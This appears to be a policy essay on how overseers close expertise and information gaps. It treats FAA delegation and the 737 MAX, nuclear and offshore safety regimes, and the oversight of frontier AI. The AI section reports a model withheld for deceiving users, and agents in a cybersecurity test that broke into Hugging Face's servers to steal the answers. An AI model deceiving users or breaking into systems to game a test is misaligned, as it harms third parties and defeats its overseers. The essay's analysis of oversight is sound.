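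The test birds should hit the engine where it is most vulnerable. In most modern engines this is the front edge of a fan blade, but it can also be the blade's root or its rear tip. The location depends partly on the bird's weight and speed, which affect how large a slice of bird each blade cuts, so a faster bird is not always a harder test. The FAA uses 200 knots, roughly an airliner's speed at takeoff and landing, and says that a higher speed would put less stress on the blade. Critics want 250 knots, the speed limit below 10,000 feet, and the pilots' union doubts that anyone has proved the FAA's claim. Systems engineers, materials scientists, statisticians and ornithologists can all contribute, but they ultimately have to make a judgement.

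Downer's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A test is informative only if it resembles real flight in the ways that matter, and no rulebook can list all of those ways.
2. Somebody must therefore interpret the test, which takes tacit knowledge of the technology.
3. FAA staff don't build aircraft, so they lack this knowledge and would still lack it with unlimited money.
4. The FAA therefore leaves technical judgements to people who have the knowledge, and judges whether those people deserve its trust.

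The last step is second-order regulation, in which the FAA assesses the people who design a technology instead of the technology itself. An official who can't tell whether a flight computer is safe may still be able to tell which engineers are careful and which care mostly about promotion. Regular contact with designees also lets the FAA hear which designs and teams other engineers distrust. A regulator at Britain's Ministry of Defence told an interviewer that a single company could contain "pockets that you wouldn't trust to program a fruit machine" and others that were fit for safety-critical work. In 1998 the US National Research Council similarly recommended that the FAA concentrate on the competence and integrity of design teams and spend less effort looking for problems in specific designs.

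Downer argues that FAA staff are close enough to aircraft design to have what Collins and Evans call interactional expertise.

### Whether the barrier is inevitable

The bird-strike test is good evidence that certification needs judgement, but weaker evidence that the FAA could never acquire that judgement, because the FAA delegated much more in some fields than in others. A 1989 review of its work on the Boeing 747-400 found that branches responsible for advanced computer systems had delegated an estimated 75 to 95 per cent of test plans, while those responsible for aircraft structures had delegated the least. FAA engineers build neither wings nor flight computers, so if their only obstacle were that they don't build aircraft, they should have been about equally dependent on manufacturers in both fields. The difference suggests that they had fallen behind mainly where the technology was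 new.

The FAA had also made little effort to catch up. It set up a programme of in-house specialists in subjects such as propulsion and avionics and identified 23 posts that it needed, but it authorised only 11 and filled eight. When Congress's auditors reviewed the training records of 90 certification engineers in 2004, they found that 43 per cent had received little or no technical training that directly supported certification. Many had taken management courses instead.

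Downer replies that better-trained staff would still depend on the manufacturers' tacit knowledge, and that the only alternative is a government agency as large as the industry. This is convincing if the FAA has to check everything, but an agency can also check a sample, as health inspectors do with restaurants. Downer thinks the FAA cannot do even that. If he is right, the FAA has a serious problem, because it can never find out whether its trust was justified. Engineers whose colleagues respect them can still be wrong, as those responsible for the space shuttle's boosters were. If the FAA had enough specialists to examine a few critical systems closely, it would have at least some independent evidence about its designees.

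When the FAA relies on the judgement of manufacturers' employees, it also takes on the industry's assumptions. Aviation engineers generally define a safe aircraft as one that doesn't crash. Downer reports that this has made it hard for the FAA to require equipment that would help people survive a crash, such as smoke hoods and backward-facing seats, although about 80 per cent of US airline accidents are survivable. Part of the reason is that airlines dislike the cost. But a designee who left out crash survival would not have broken a rule or hidden a fact.

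### Aligned interests

The consumer advocate Ralph Nader and his co-author Wesley Smith complained that the FAA relied on an "honor system". Several official reviews examined the conflict of interest and largely dismissed it, on the grounds that a manufacturer wants safe aircraft as much as the FAA does because crashes lead to lawsuits and lost sales.

Downer finds it credible that manufacturers have their own incentives to build safe aircraft. In the 1970s and 1980s, the DC-10 had a series of well-publicised accidents. One airline took out full-page advertisements to say that it owned no DC-10s. Other airlines cancelled their options to buy the aircraft, few ordered its successor, and the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, eventually had to merge with Boeing. An engineer also told Downer that everyone on a project knows their families will fly on the aircraft.

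But Downer had doubts. A manufacturer may stake the whole company on a new design, and certification failures are extremely expensive, so market pressure probably affects how much risk it accepts. An engineer who helped build a system is unlikely to be its most impartial judge. And if manufacturers' interests really matched the public's, it is hard to see why the FAA would need to certify aircraft at all. Downer nevertheless concluded that these criticisms were largely moot, because almost everyone agreed there were few alternatives.

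The DC-10's history also shows why aligned interests may not be enough. The manufacturer suffered the consequences of the plane's accidents over many years, and a manager who had cut a corner to avoid a delay might have changed jobs in that time.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within minutes of takeoff, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a sensor gave false readings to the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. In the Indonesian crash, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to bring it back up.

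By this time the FAA also delegated to whole organisations. Under its Organization Designation Authorization programme, a unit inside the manufacturer acts on the FAA's behalf. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA had set up this review with experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The review found that the FAA office had only two technical staff for each Boeing programme, some of them new engineers with little relevant experience.

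The FAA initially let Boeing's unit approve about 40 per cent of the MAX's certification plans, and later delegated more. It at first kept approval of the safety documents on MCAS, but later delegated that too. The reviewers criticised the FAA for knowing too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's work on it was adequate. They did not object to extensive delegation in itself.

MCAS began as a fairly mild system for high-speed turns. During development, Boeing extended it to low speeds and made it much more aggressive, but did not update the certification plans or some of the safety documents to match. Boeing had also written many of the documents as revisions of those for the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was scattered among them. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis, too late to influence the design. The reviewers concluded that the FAA "was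 not completely unaware of MCAS", but that the information had reached disconnected groups of staff, none of which could easily see what the system might do.

The Transportation Department's inspector general similarly found in June 2020 that Boeing had not given the FAA any certification documents detailing the change to MCAS. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training said they did not.

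The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) was much harsher. It accused Boeing of a "culture of concealment" and blamed regulatory capture for the FAA's weak oversight. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that Republican members called it "partisan". But some of the evidence comes from Boeing's own records. A June 2013 email describes a plan to present MCAS as part of an existing system, which would avoid extra certification requirements and pilot training. A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed to the plan. In 2016 an employee with the same role raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation, both of which contributed to the crashes, but did not pass them on to the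 FAA.

Second-order regulation depends on contact with the people who make the technical judgements. At Boeing, the Joint Authorities Technical Review found several layers of company procedure between those people and the FAA. Members of the unit had to try to solve a problem internally before taking it to FAA experts, and had to give the unit a summary of any conversation with those experts. The reviewers also found signs of undue pressure on members. The FAA therefore had trouble talking to the people it relied on, which made it harder to hear the informal doubts that Downer considers so important.

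### Withheld facts and missing skill

PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reported that the technical review found Boeing had withheld key information and the FAA had lacked the expertise to understand MCAS. The evidence for these two failures is different.

In the clearest case of withheld information, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing's analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. An FAA official would have needed no special training to see the problem, but the House Transportation Committee found that Boeing had not shared the result and that no rule required it to.

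The FAA also needed a clear account of how MCAS took its readings. The aircraft had two sensors to measure the angle between its wings and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. House Transportation Committee Democrats (2020) point out in a fact sheet for a reform bill that this violated long-standing engineering principles and an FAA requirement. An engineer who knew about the single sensor could have objected on the basis of those rules alone.

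The four-second assumption is a better example of missing skill. It allowed pilots one second to notice a fault and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser, a horizontal surface on the tail, by 0.27 degrees per second, or a little over one degree in four seconds, which Boeing assumed pilots could easily correct. The one- and three-second figures came from the FAA's own guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. The reviewers found no studies supporting these figures, and the three-second reaction time dated back decades.

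The FAA even had evidence against its own assumption. Its studies of private pilots had found that some took many seconds, or minutes, to recognise and respond to a fault. A NASA study of airline pilots also found response times much longer than the guidance allowed. But the FAA had very few certification staff who specialised in human factors, the study of how people interact with machines, and more disclosure from Boeing would not have fixed that shortage.

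In other cases the FAA lacked both the facts and the analysis. MCAS used the stabiliser in a new way, to change how the controls felt to the pilot. The reviewers, who were regulators themselves, thought that FAA technical staff who fully understood this would probably have demanded a special analysis. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise or lower the nose. The reviewers believed that FAA involvement would likely have led to a safer design. They were judging with hindsight, but their view counts against the strong form of Downer's argument because it implies that FAA engineers could have found a serious fault in software they hadn't built.

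Some FAA experts had the necessary skill but could not use it. The House investigators described cases in which FAA specialists judged a Boeing design potentially unsafe and their managers sided with Boeing. In a draft survey of FAA safety staff, 49 per cent of respondents believed the agency would not address safety concerns, and 43 per cent thought it delegated too much.

### The 2020 law and the door plug

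In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which addresses both kinds of failure. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the individuals who act for it inside a manufacturer. It must also check the assumptions about pilots' behaviour behind a critical new design feature before delegating that feature's approval. The disclosure duty is easier to carry out than the check on assumptions, which requires human-factors specialists that the FAA lacked.

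In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's workers had removed the panel for a repair in the factory and put it back without the four bolts meant to hold it. The board blamed Boeing's training and supervision of its workers, and also criticised the FAA's surveillance of the factory.

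This was a mistake in building the aircraft, so better disclosure about the design would not have prevented it. Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates did not cause it either, because the FAA had taken back that authority for the MAX in 2019 and cleared this aircraft itself. But by the final check, a cabin wall covered the place where the bolts should have been, so the FAA gained little by making the final judgement itself.

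The FAA responded by limiting MAX production to 38 aircraft a month, a cap it had raised to 47 by the summer of 2026 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). Meanwhile, it began to return Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternate weeks for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft (FAA, 2025). On 20 July 2026, Boeing regained the authority for all aircraft of both types. The FAA (2026) explained that the two had made comparable findings about production quality over eight months.

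This did not give Boeing the power to certify its own designs, as the aviation magazine Airways points out. The FAA certified the largest version of the MAX in October 2026, which also triggered new safety requirements across the MAX fleet, according to *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026). But Boeing's unit still does delegated certification work, under an authorisation the FAA renewed in 2025 for three years.

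The alternating weeks were a sensible way to test whether the FAA could rely on Boeing's judgement, because the FAA did the same job as Boeing and compared the results. However, Boeing knew about the comparison, which could not reveal faults that both sets of inspectors missed. It was also possible only because Boeing builds dozens of nearly identical aircraft a month to a design that the FAA has already approved. The FAA could have had its own engineers repeat some of Boeing's analysis of MCAS, but that would have taken far more skill than checking a finished aircraft.

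The FAA says the change will free its inspectors to look for problems earlier in production. If they do, they will have a better chance of noticing defects such as missing bolts.

### Why flying is so safe

An obvious objection is that airliners are so safe that the FAA's expertise gap can't matter much. In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review put the five-year worldwide average at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. US airlines had lost one passenger to an accident in more than ten years.

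Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, accepts that aviation's safety record is real but thinks the FAA's tests and calculations cannot explain it. The FAA expects each safety-critical system to run for more than a billion flight hours, on average, before it fails. Demonstrating this directly would take more than 114,000 years of testing. Engineers therefore rely on backups. If a component has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given period, and an identical backup fails independently, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million. But failures are often not independent. Birds fly in flocks, for example, so a collision that stops one engine may well stop the other.

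According to Downer, the FAA's predictions are accurate because they really rest on the record of earlier aircraft. Three habits of the industry make this possible:

- **Designs change slowly.** Manufacturers waited until military aircraft had used electronic flight controls and composite materials for decades before they put them in airliners, although both promised large savings in fuel.
- **Aircraft fly a great deal.** Airlines operate thousands of similar aircraft almost continuously, so even rare faults eventually appear.
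- **Investigators study the failures.** After two Comet airliners broke up in 1953 and 1954, they found that the corners of the square windows had caused cracks that earlier tests had missed. Airliners now have rounded windows.

Downer's main evidence is Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which broke with the standard design in almost every respect. It had only one serious accident in 27 years, but only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights, while Boeing 737s made about 232 million in the same period. If Concorde's risk had been one crash in 2.5 million flights, the chance of any crash in 50,000 flights would have been about 2 per cent. Airliners of its time were less safe than that, and one accident is not much evidence, but Concorde, which regulators had approved, was probably a good deal more dangerous than ordinary airliners.

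The MAX crashes show a weakness in relying on earlier aircraft. The MAX was the twelfth variation on a 1967 design, and FAA rules required Boeing to reassess only the parts that had changed and the areas they affected. The technical reviewers found that this worked for separate changes but not for their combined effects. MCAS also had a predecessor on a military tanker, as one would expect from Downer's account, but the MAX version differed from it in important ways. An overseer can use an old aircraft's record to judge a new one only if it has the technical skill to recognise where the two differ.

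Learning from accidents can also be too slow. Nine days after the Indonesian crash, the FAA ordered changes to the MAX's flight manual to tell pilots what to do if the stabiliser moved unexpectedly. The Ethiopian crash happened four months later.

Aviation's safety record is weak evidence that delegated judgement works for new technology, and Downer does not think other industries can copy it. Nuclear reactors are too few and too varied to build up the same experience. Japan's regulator aims for less than one large release per million reactor-years, which 400 reactors would take 2,500 years to accumulate. Nuclear regulators therefore have to depend on the tests and models that aviation regulators only appear to depend on. At Fukushima, the assessments had wrongly treated the backup generators as independent of one another. Regulators of any technology whose design changes quickly, including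 AI, may also have to depend on tests and models.

Reactors share pumps, valves and other components, and the failure data that US nuclear companies collect can improve estimates of ordinary breakdowns. The data are much less useful for a rare event that disables many components at once, as the tsunami did.

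## How older industries have tried to narrow the gap

Nuclear and offshore regulators can't rely on millions of flights to reveal a design's faults, as aviation regulators can. Governments and companies have therefore tried to supply the missing knowledge by setting up public expert bodies, making operators argue in writing that their plants are safe, having operators inspect one another, and stationing inspectors at plants or paying them more.

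### Technical support organisations

A technical support organisation mainly provides skills that the regulator lacks. Its specialists check an operator's analysis and advise the regulator, which makes the decision. If they also do research, they can fill some gaps in knowledge that the regulator and the operator share.

Until 2025 France's nuclear regulator, ASN, relied on the Institute for Radiation Protection and Nuclear Safety (IRSN) for expert advice. ASN had about 500 officials and IRSN about 1,600 staff, according to a committee record of the Assemblée nationale. IRSN belonged to the state, and five ministers supervised it jointly, including those for health, research and the armed forces, according to IRSN. The state also owns EDF, the main nuclear operator, so IRSN's independence rested on having its own staff, research and management. In 2024 it delivered 399 pieces of work to ASN,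 including 179 formal expert opinions (ASNR (2025)). These output figures show how heavily ASN used IRSN, but not how often the advice changed a decision.

A French law of May 2024 merged ASN and IRSN into a new regulator, ASNR, which opened on 1 January 2025. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the government wanted to strengthen the regulator's independence and resources by adding IRSN's technical skills. Japan had made a similar choice when its nuclear regulator absorbed JNES.

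The trade union confederation CGT opposed the merger, arguing in its *Annexe sur le projet de fusion ASN avec l'IRSN* that whoever takes a decision should not control the risk assessment that comes before it. This concern is different from the objection from expertise, since both sides wanted the experts to stay independent of EDF, but it is reasonable. At the FAA, managers sided with Boeing against their own specialists, and the public learned of it only after two crashes. When a separate body publishes its advice, outsiders can see if the regulator rejects it.

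Much therefore depends on publication. FNEE-CGT (2023), a CGT federation, objected that the bill would let the recipient of an expert opinion set the conditions for publishing it. ASNR reported in March 2026 that it had defined its publication arrangements. These arrangements will protect ASNR's experts best if it publishes their opinions in full, including those it doesn't follow.

In November 2026 ASNR opened a €9 million test facility for passive safety systems, which remove heat from a reactor through natural processes such as convection and condensation. *ASNR opens passive safety system testing facility* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the results will improve the computer models ASNR uses to assess new reactors. Companies have not settled their designs, so ASNR is studying the general physics before they submit their safety files. This is good evidence that an overseer can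 learn from its own experiments as well as from an operator.

However, ASNR collaborates with EDF's research teams, which could influence what it chooses to study. It also says that specialists are so scarce that staff need to move between ASNR and the organisations it oversees. An ethics committee set up in December 2025 advises on these moves.

Even a large expert regulator needs some outside help. In October 2026 ASNR, the French nuclear regulator, invited bids from independent firms to review EDF's environmental impact study for two new reactors at Gravelines, according to La Lettre's *L'ASNR cherche un appui technique sur le dossier des EPR2 de Gravelines* (2026). The regulator will choose the firm, which gives EDF less influence over the review.

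### Safety cases

Lord Cullen's inquiry concluded that the Piper Alpha disaster began when the night shift started a pump whose safety valve another crew had removed for maintenance. An inspector checking a list of equipment could easily have missed the weakness in communication between shifts. Cullen recommended that the operator of each offshore installation write a safety case and submit it to the regulator for acceptance.

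Cullen's scheme shifted the burden of proof from the inspector, who has to find a violation under detailed rules, to the operator, who has to show that it has identified the major hazards and controlled them. Safety cases mainly help when the overseer lacks facts the operator has, because the operator must hand over its analysis. They can also reduce ignorance that both share, if writing the case leads the operator to look for hazards it hadn't considered.

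A regulator needs staff who can find faults in an operator's safety case. Offshore regulators in Britain and Norway phased out their "checklist" inspectors in favour of engineers and other specialists, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018). These specialists suggest improvements to an operator's plans, then visit the installation to check that the operator is following them. Both governments gave their regulators the money and freedom to make this change. The Board thought that the United States could not practically copy the system, partly because the country has many more offshore facilities.

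Johnson (2014) argues in *Economic recession and a crisis of regulation in safety-critical industries* that many countries have adopted performance-based regulation, which sets goals instead of detailed rules, without enough engineers. Johnson says many rely on teams who know how to manage a regulatory process but not the details of a complex system. Regulators often earn less than people in industry, and many of the best engineers left after the financial crisis.

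The criticism is strong because judging a safety case takes more expertise than enforcing a fixed rule. An inspector can use a stopwatch to enforce a rule that a valve must close within ten seconds, but judging whether the operator has made the valve safe enough requires knowing whether ten seconds is fast enough. Inspectors who don't know may end up judging the people who wrote the safety case, which is second-order regulation, or merely checking that the document is complete.

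At hazardous industrial plants in France, consulting firms write most safety cases for the operators, according to Le Coze and Journé in *The Regulator–Regulatee Relationship in High-Hazard Industry Sectors*. Inspectors can demand a review by another expert, but the operator chooses and pays the reviewer. This arrangement also matters for private auditors of AI. Inspectors get independent help from Ineris, a public institute that helps train them but also sells services to companies.

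Safety cases can also become too long to be useful. The Hazards Forum's *Risk, Regulation and Innovation* describes a 2026 meeting of about 30 senior practitioners from hazardous industries and their regulators. Participants complained that offshore cases now run to between 400 and 800 pages, and that few of the workers they are meant to protect will ever read one. They suggested that a day on site with an experienced inspector might reveal more than the document. Companies have an interest in reducing paperwork, but regulators also took part in the meeting.

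There is little evidence on how much safety cases or similar requirements reduce accidents. Norway's offshore regulator estimated that the risk of a major accident had fallen by about half in a decade, but major accidents are too rare to confirm this. The Transportation Research Board found only one study that could support a causal claim, and it concerned pollution. It covered more than 30,000 US factories and found that state rules requiring pollution prevention plans had cut toxic emissions by about 30 per cent. After six years the improvement was no longer statistically significant, perhaps because the plans had become routine.

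### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during mid-air refuelling and reached a very hot pipe. The design flaws that made this possible were introduced between about 1969 and 1989.

Britain's Ministry of Defence began requiring safety cases for military aircraft in 2002. For the Nimrod, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases of the safety case and a ministry team did the third. The defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review of the Nimrod accident, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a careful one would have prevented the accident.

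Haddon-Cave explains in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* that BAE left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified". The fire hazard was among them. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE deliberately did not disclose how much it had left unfinished. The ministry's team did not read BAE's reports carefully and later classified the fire hazard as "tolerable". QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the reports.

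Withheld facts were part of the problem, but the ministry and QinetiQ also failed to use the reports they had. It takes little engineering skill to ask why a finished safety case has so many open hazards. The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, much as NASA had come to accept damage to its boosters. Haddon-Cave thought the rupture of a hot-air duct on another Nimrod in November 2004 should have been a "wake up call".

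The people who flew and maintained the aircraft might have challenged the assumption, but they had no part in writing the case, and very few knew it existed. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) noted that witnesses at Cullen's later inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had made similar complaints. One former railway inspector said that auditors checked whether companies followed their safety cases but seldom asked whether the cases were adequate.

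Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable. He wanted them shorter, and he wanted crews and maintenance staff to play a major role in them. He also wanted them renamed "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the system was safe. He recommended that the regulator and the armed services write them in-house. This could bring in more practical knowledge, but a regulator that helps write a case may find that case harder to criticise.

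The ministry that accepted the Nimrod's safety case also operated the aircraft, so the failure was not a test of independent regulation. Haddon-Cave recommended a new independent airworthiness authority. The failure is therefore a reason both to separate the overseer from the operator and to give the overseer more skill.

### Peer review among operators

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. By 2010, it was visiting each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. About a third of a typical 20-person team were permanent inspectors, another third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies for that one inspection. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks, then spent two weeks on site.

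The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can address all three conditions because operators give it their data, its inspectors know how to run a plant, and it shares lessons from each site with the others. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill concluded that INPO had avoided the expertise gap common among government inspectors.

Operators share their knowledge with INPO partly because an accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. They also save money, since the industry's insurer charges lower premiums for plants with good INPO ratings. Each year INPO's president met the chief executives of the 26 nuclear companies in private and revealed every site's grade, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why at the meeting.

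INPO gives a plant's results only to these executives and to site managers, and it removes the site's name from the lessons it circulates. Confidentiality makes it easier for engineers to admit mistakes, because they needn't worry that critics or competitors will use the admission against the company. INPO also meets with the NRC four times a year and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants.

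The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had a notable success at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which drew on both its own knowledge and influence and the legal power of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems there in December 1984. Some employees had been sleeping on the job. INPO pressed the company to improve, but the NRC eventually had to order the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

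Confidentiality also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the regulator uses INPO's findings. GAO (1991) recommended that the NRC issue its own safety notices even if INPO had sent out similar ones, so that the public would have full access to the information. An anti-nuclear group founded by Ralph Nader later obtained confidential INPO reports for 1992 and 1993 and compared them with the NRC's public ones. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*, the group said the NRC had mentioned fewer than half of the shortcomings INPO had found. Some of the omitted shortcomings may have been minor, but the public could not have known about them without the leak.

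US nuclear plants had far fewer emergency shutdowns after INPO's creation, but the NRC was also changing its oversight after Three Mile Island, so the drop can't all be attributed to INPO.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill wanted the offshore industry to create an institute like the nuclear industry's INPO to supplement government regulation. But it doubted that the industry could simply copy INPO. Nuclear companies ran a few designs at fixed sites, while oil companies used many technologies in many places. Oil companies also competed more directly and might not want a rival's engineers to see their equipment. The commission insisted that any new institute be separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), because a lobbying group would not be credible as a safety inspector.

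### Resident inspectors and competitive pay

The NRC permanently posts at least two inspectors at each US nuclear plant. This mainly gives the regulator information it would otherwise lack, because the inspectors see how the plant runs between scheduled inspections. An MMS inspector who announced a visit to an oil rig might have found that the crew had stopped work, but a nuclear plant can't easily stop work for an inspector who is there all year. Daily contact with operators can also build the inspectors' skill.

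Resident inspectors risk coming to see the plant's problems as its managers do. Their presence is also not enough by itself. NISA had about 100 resident inspectors near Japan's nuclear plants, and operators still falsified safety records. An inspector who knows the control room well may know little about earthquakes or metal fatigue, so resident inspectors need to be able to call on specialists elsewhere.

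Some nuclear regulators try to give inspectors practical knowledge without a long posting. *The Safety Culture of the Regulator* (McBride, 2021) describes internships in which new inspectors spend one or two weeks with an operator and may work a night shift in the control room. The regulator chooses a site outside the inspector's own territory and agrees not to use the visit for oversight. This reduces the risk that inspectors will grow too close to the people they will inspect. But the regulator also avoids sites with safety problems, so new inspectors don't learn what a badly run plant looks like.

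Higher pay addresses a lack of skill by helping regulators recruit and keep experts. INPO sets its salaries to match the nuclear industry's. Its 2010 budget, funded by nuclear companies, was $99 million, or a little under $1 million for each of the country's 104 reactors. A government could charge companies a similar fee to pay its own experts, but public agencies usually face salary limits. The US Interior Department's special pay rates for oil and gas staff helped only somewhat.

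The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill thought regulators were unlikely ever to have expertise "truly commensurate with that of private industry", because the industry pays more and has deeper knowledge. This is probably right, but an overseer needs only enough experts to choose what to examine and to recognise a weak answer.

### Which devices keep the overseer in control

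The best measures give the overseer knowledge that the operator can't easily withhold or shape. ASNR can repeat an experiment in its own laboratory, and an NRC inspector can walk into a control room at night. Competitive pay helps the overseer keep people who know which experiment to run or which room to enter. All of these measures leave the decision with the overseer, although its staff may still hope to work for an operator one day.

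Safety cases and peer review can bring out more facts than an overseer could collect alone, but they leave more control with the industry. An operator decides what goes into its safety case, and INPO decides what to tell the public. Both methods are valuable additions if the overseer can demand the underlying data and has engineers who can interpret it. Without those engineers, a safety case may only give a regulator more documents to approve. Governments should hire them before introducing safety cases, or at least at the same time.

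An overseer can take years to build its own knowledge. IRSN made recommendations on passive safety systems in 2016, and the French facility for testing them opened ten years later. That may be soon enough for reactors still in design, but it would be far too slow for a technology that changes several times a year.

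## What overseers of frontier AI can and cannot see

An overseer can't test a frontier AI model without knowing that it exists. Nuclear and offshore regulators rarely have this problem, but AI developers keep some models unreleased, including ones they use internally, and release others only in part. Missing information is therefore a bigger part of the gap between overseers and operators in AI than in those older industries.

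### What only the developer knows

Five kinds of facts matter most for safety: which unreleased models a developer has, how it trained its models, what its own tests found, what has gone wrong, and how its staff use the models.

Outsiders can rarely detect an unreleased model. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model tended to deceive users (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). If OpenAI had shelved the model without comment, regulators might never have heard of it.

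Outsiders also can't tell from a model's answers exactly how the developer trained it. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) notes that a California law older than the state's frontier AI rules makes developers post documentation about their training data. But that law applies to systems the public can use, so it doesn't help with a model that stays inside the company.

Test results are easier to obtain for a released model, because outsiders can run similar tests themselves. They can't do this for an unreleased model, and they can't see a bad result that the developer left out of its report.

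Outsiders sometimes discover an incident because they are the victims. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers. Mission Local reports that about 700 agents joined the attack. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and contained it five days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. The same month, Anthropic revealed that its agents had compromised at least three organisations, which it had not named by late September.

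Outsiders see almost nothing of how staff use models inside an AI company, and most of what they know is what executives choose to tell them. For example, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) cites a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90 per cent of the company's internal code.

### Rules that depend on hidden facts

Internal deployment means a system does real work but only its developer can use it. Kwon and Casper argue that such a system can be riskier than the public version of the same model. Developers often use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and they may let a system change code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. An internal model also doesn't attract the user complaints, independent research and press coverage that can alert a regulator to problems with a public model.

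Their main argument is that enforcement becomes circular. A regulator normally establishes that a law covers an activity and then uses its legal powers to demand information. Suppose a law covers models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, and a company builds one for its own research. Only the company knows how much computation it used. The regulator needs that figure to show that the law covers the company, but it can't demand the figure until it has shown this.

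Kwon and Casper's clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025. It would let the Department of Energy request code, training data and model weights (the numbers that a developer adjusts during training), but the department would have to know whom to ask. The bill's ban on deploying a model without complying would apply only if the model left the developer's custody. A company could use a powerful model internally for years, in breach of the duty to cooperate, and the government might find out only from a whistleblower.

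The argument is correct, but the circular problem it describes is easier to solve than it sounds. Few companies can afford to train frontier models, and regulators can guess who most of them are. A law can also require companies to report first, just as tax law requires people to file a return before the tax office knows what they earned. New York has done this by requiring large developers to register. But Kwon and Casper point out that the register identifies the companies, not the models they use internally, which are harder to find out about.

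California's legislature seems to have noticed the difficulty. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires the state's technology department to review the law's definitions each year and consider whether outsiders can verify which companies and models they cover.

Internal models also change more often than released ones. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then retrains and connects to new tools every day in February. By March it may be able to do much more, although no single change seemed large enough to report.

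### What developers have to disclose

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and both place their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and companies can sign a code of practice that sets out how to comply.

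| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a model | Public report, with summaries of large developers' risk assessments | Much the same as California | Detailed report to regulators on the riskiest models |
| Internal use | Confidential summaries of large developers' risk assessments, normally every three months | Much the same as California | Mainly a high-level description of the developer's safety processes |
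| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent risk | Reports on incidents throughout a model's life, including before release |
| Independent checks | None required | None required | Regulators can request more documents but rely heavily on developers' reports |

These laws give overseers facts they would otherwise lack, but leave much to the developer's judgment. California and New York require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. California also lets a developer propose a different "reasonable schedule" for the summaries due every three months. In Europe, the developer judges whether a model has changed enough to need a new assessment. Kwon and Casper think the EU rules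 probably cover most internal use, but nobody has tested this interpretation.

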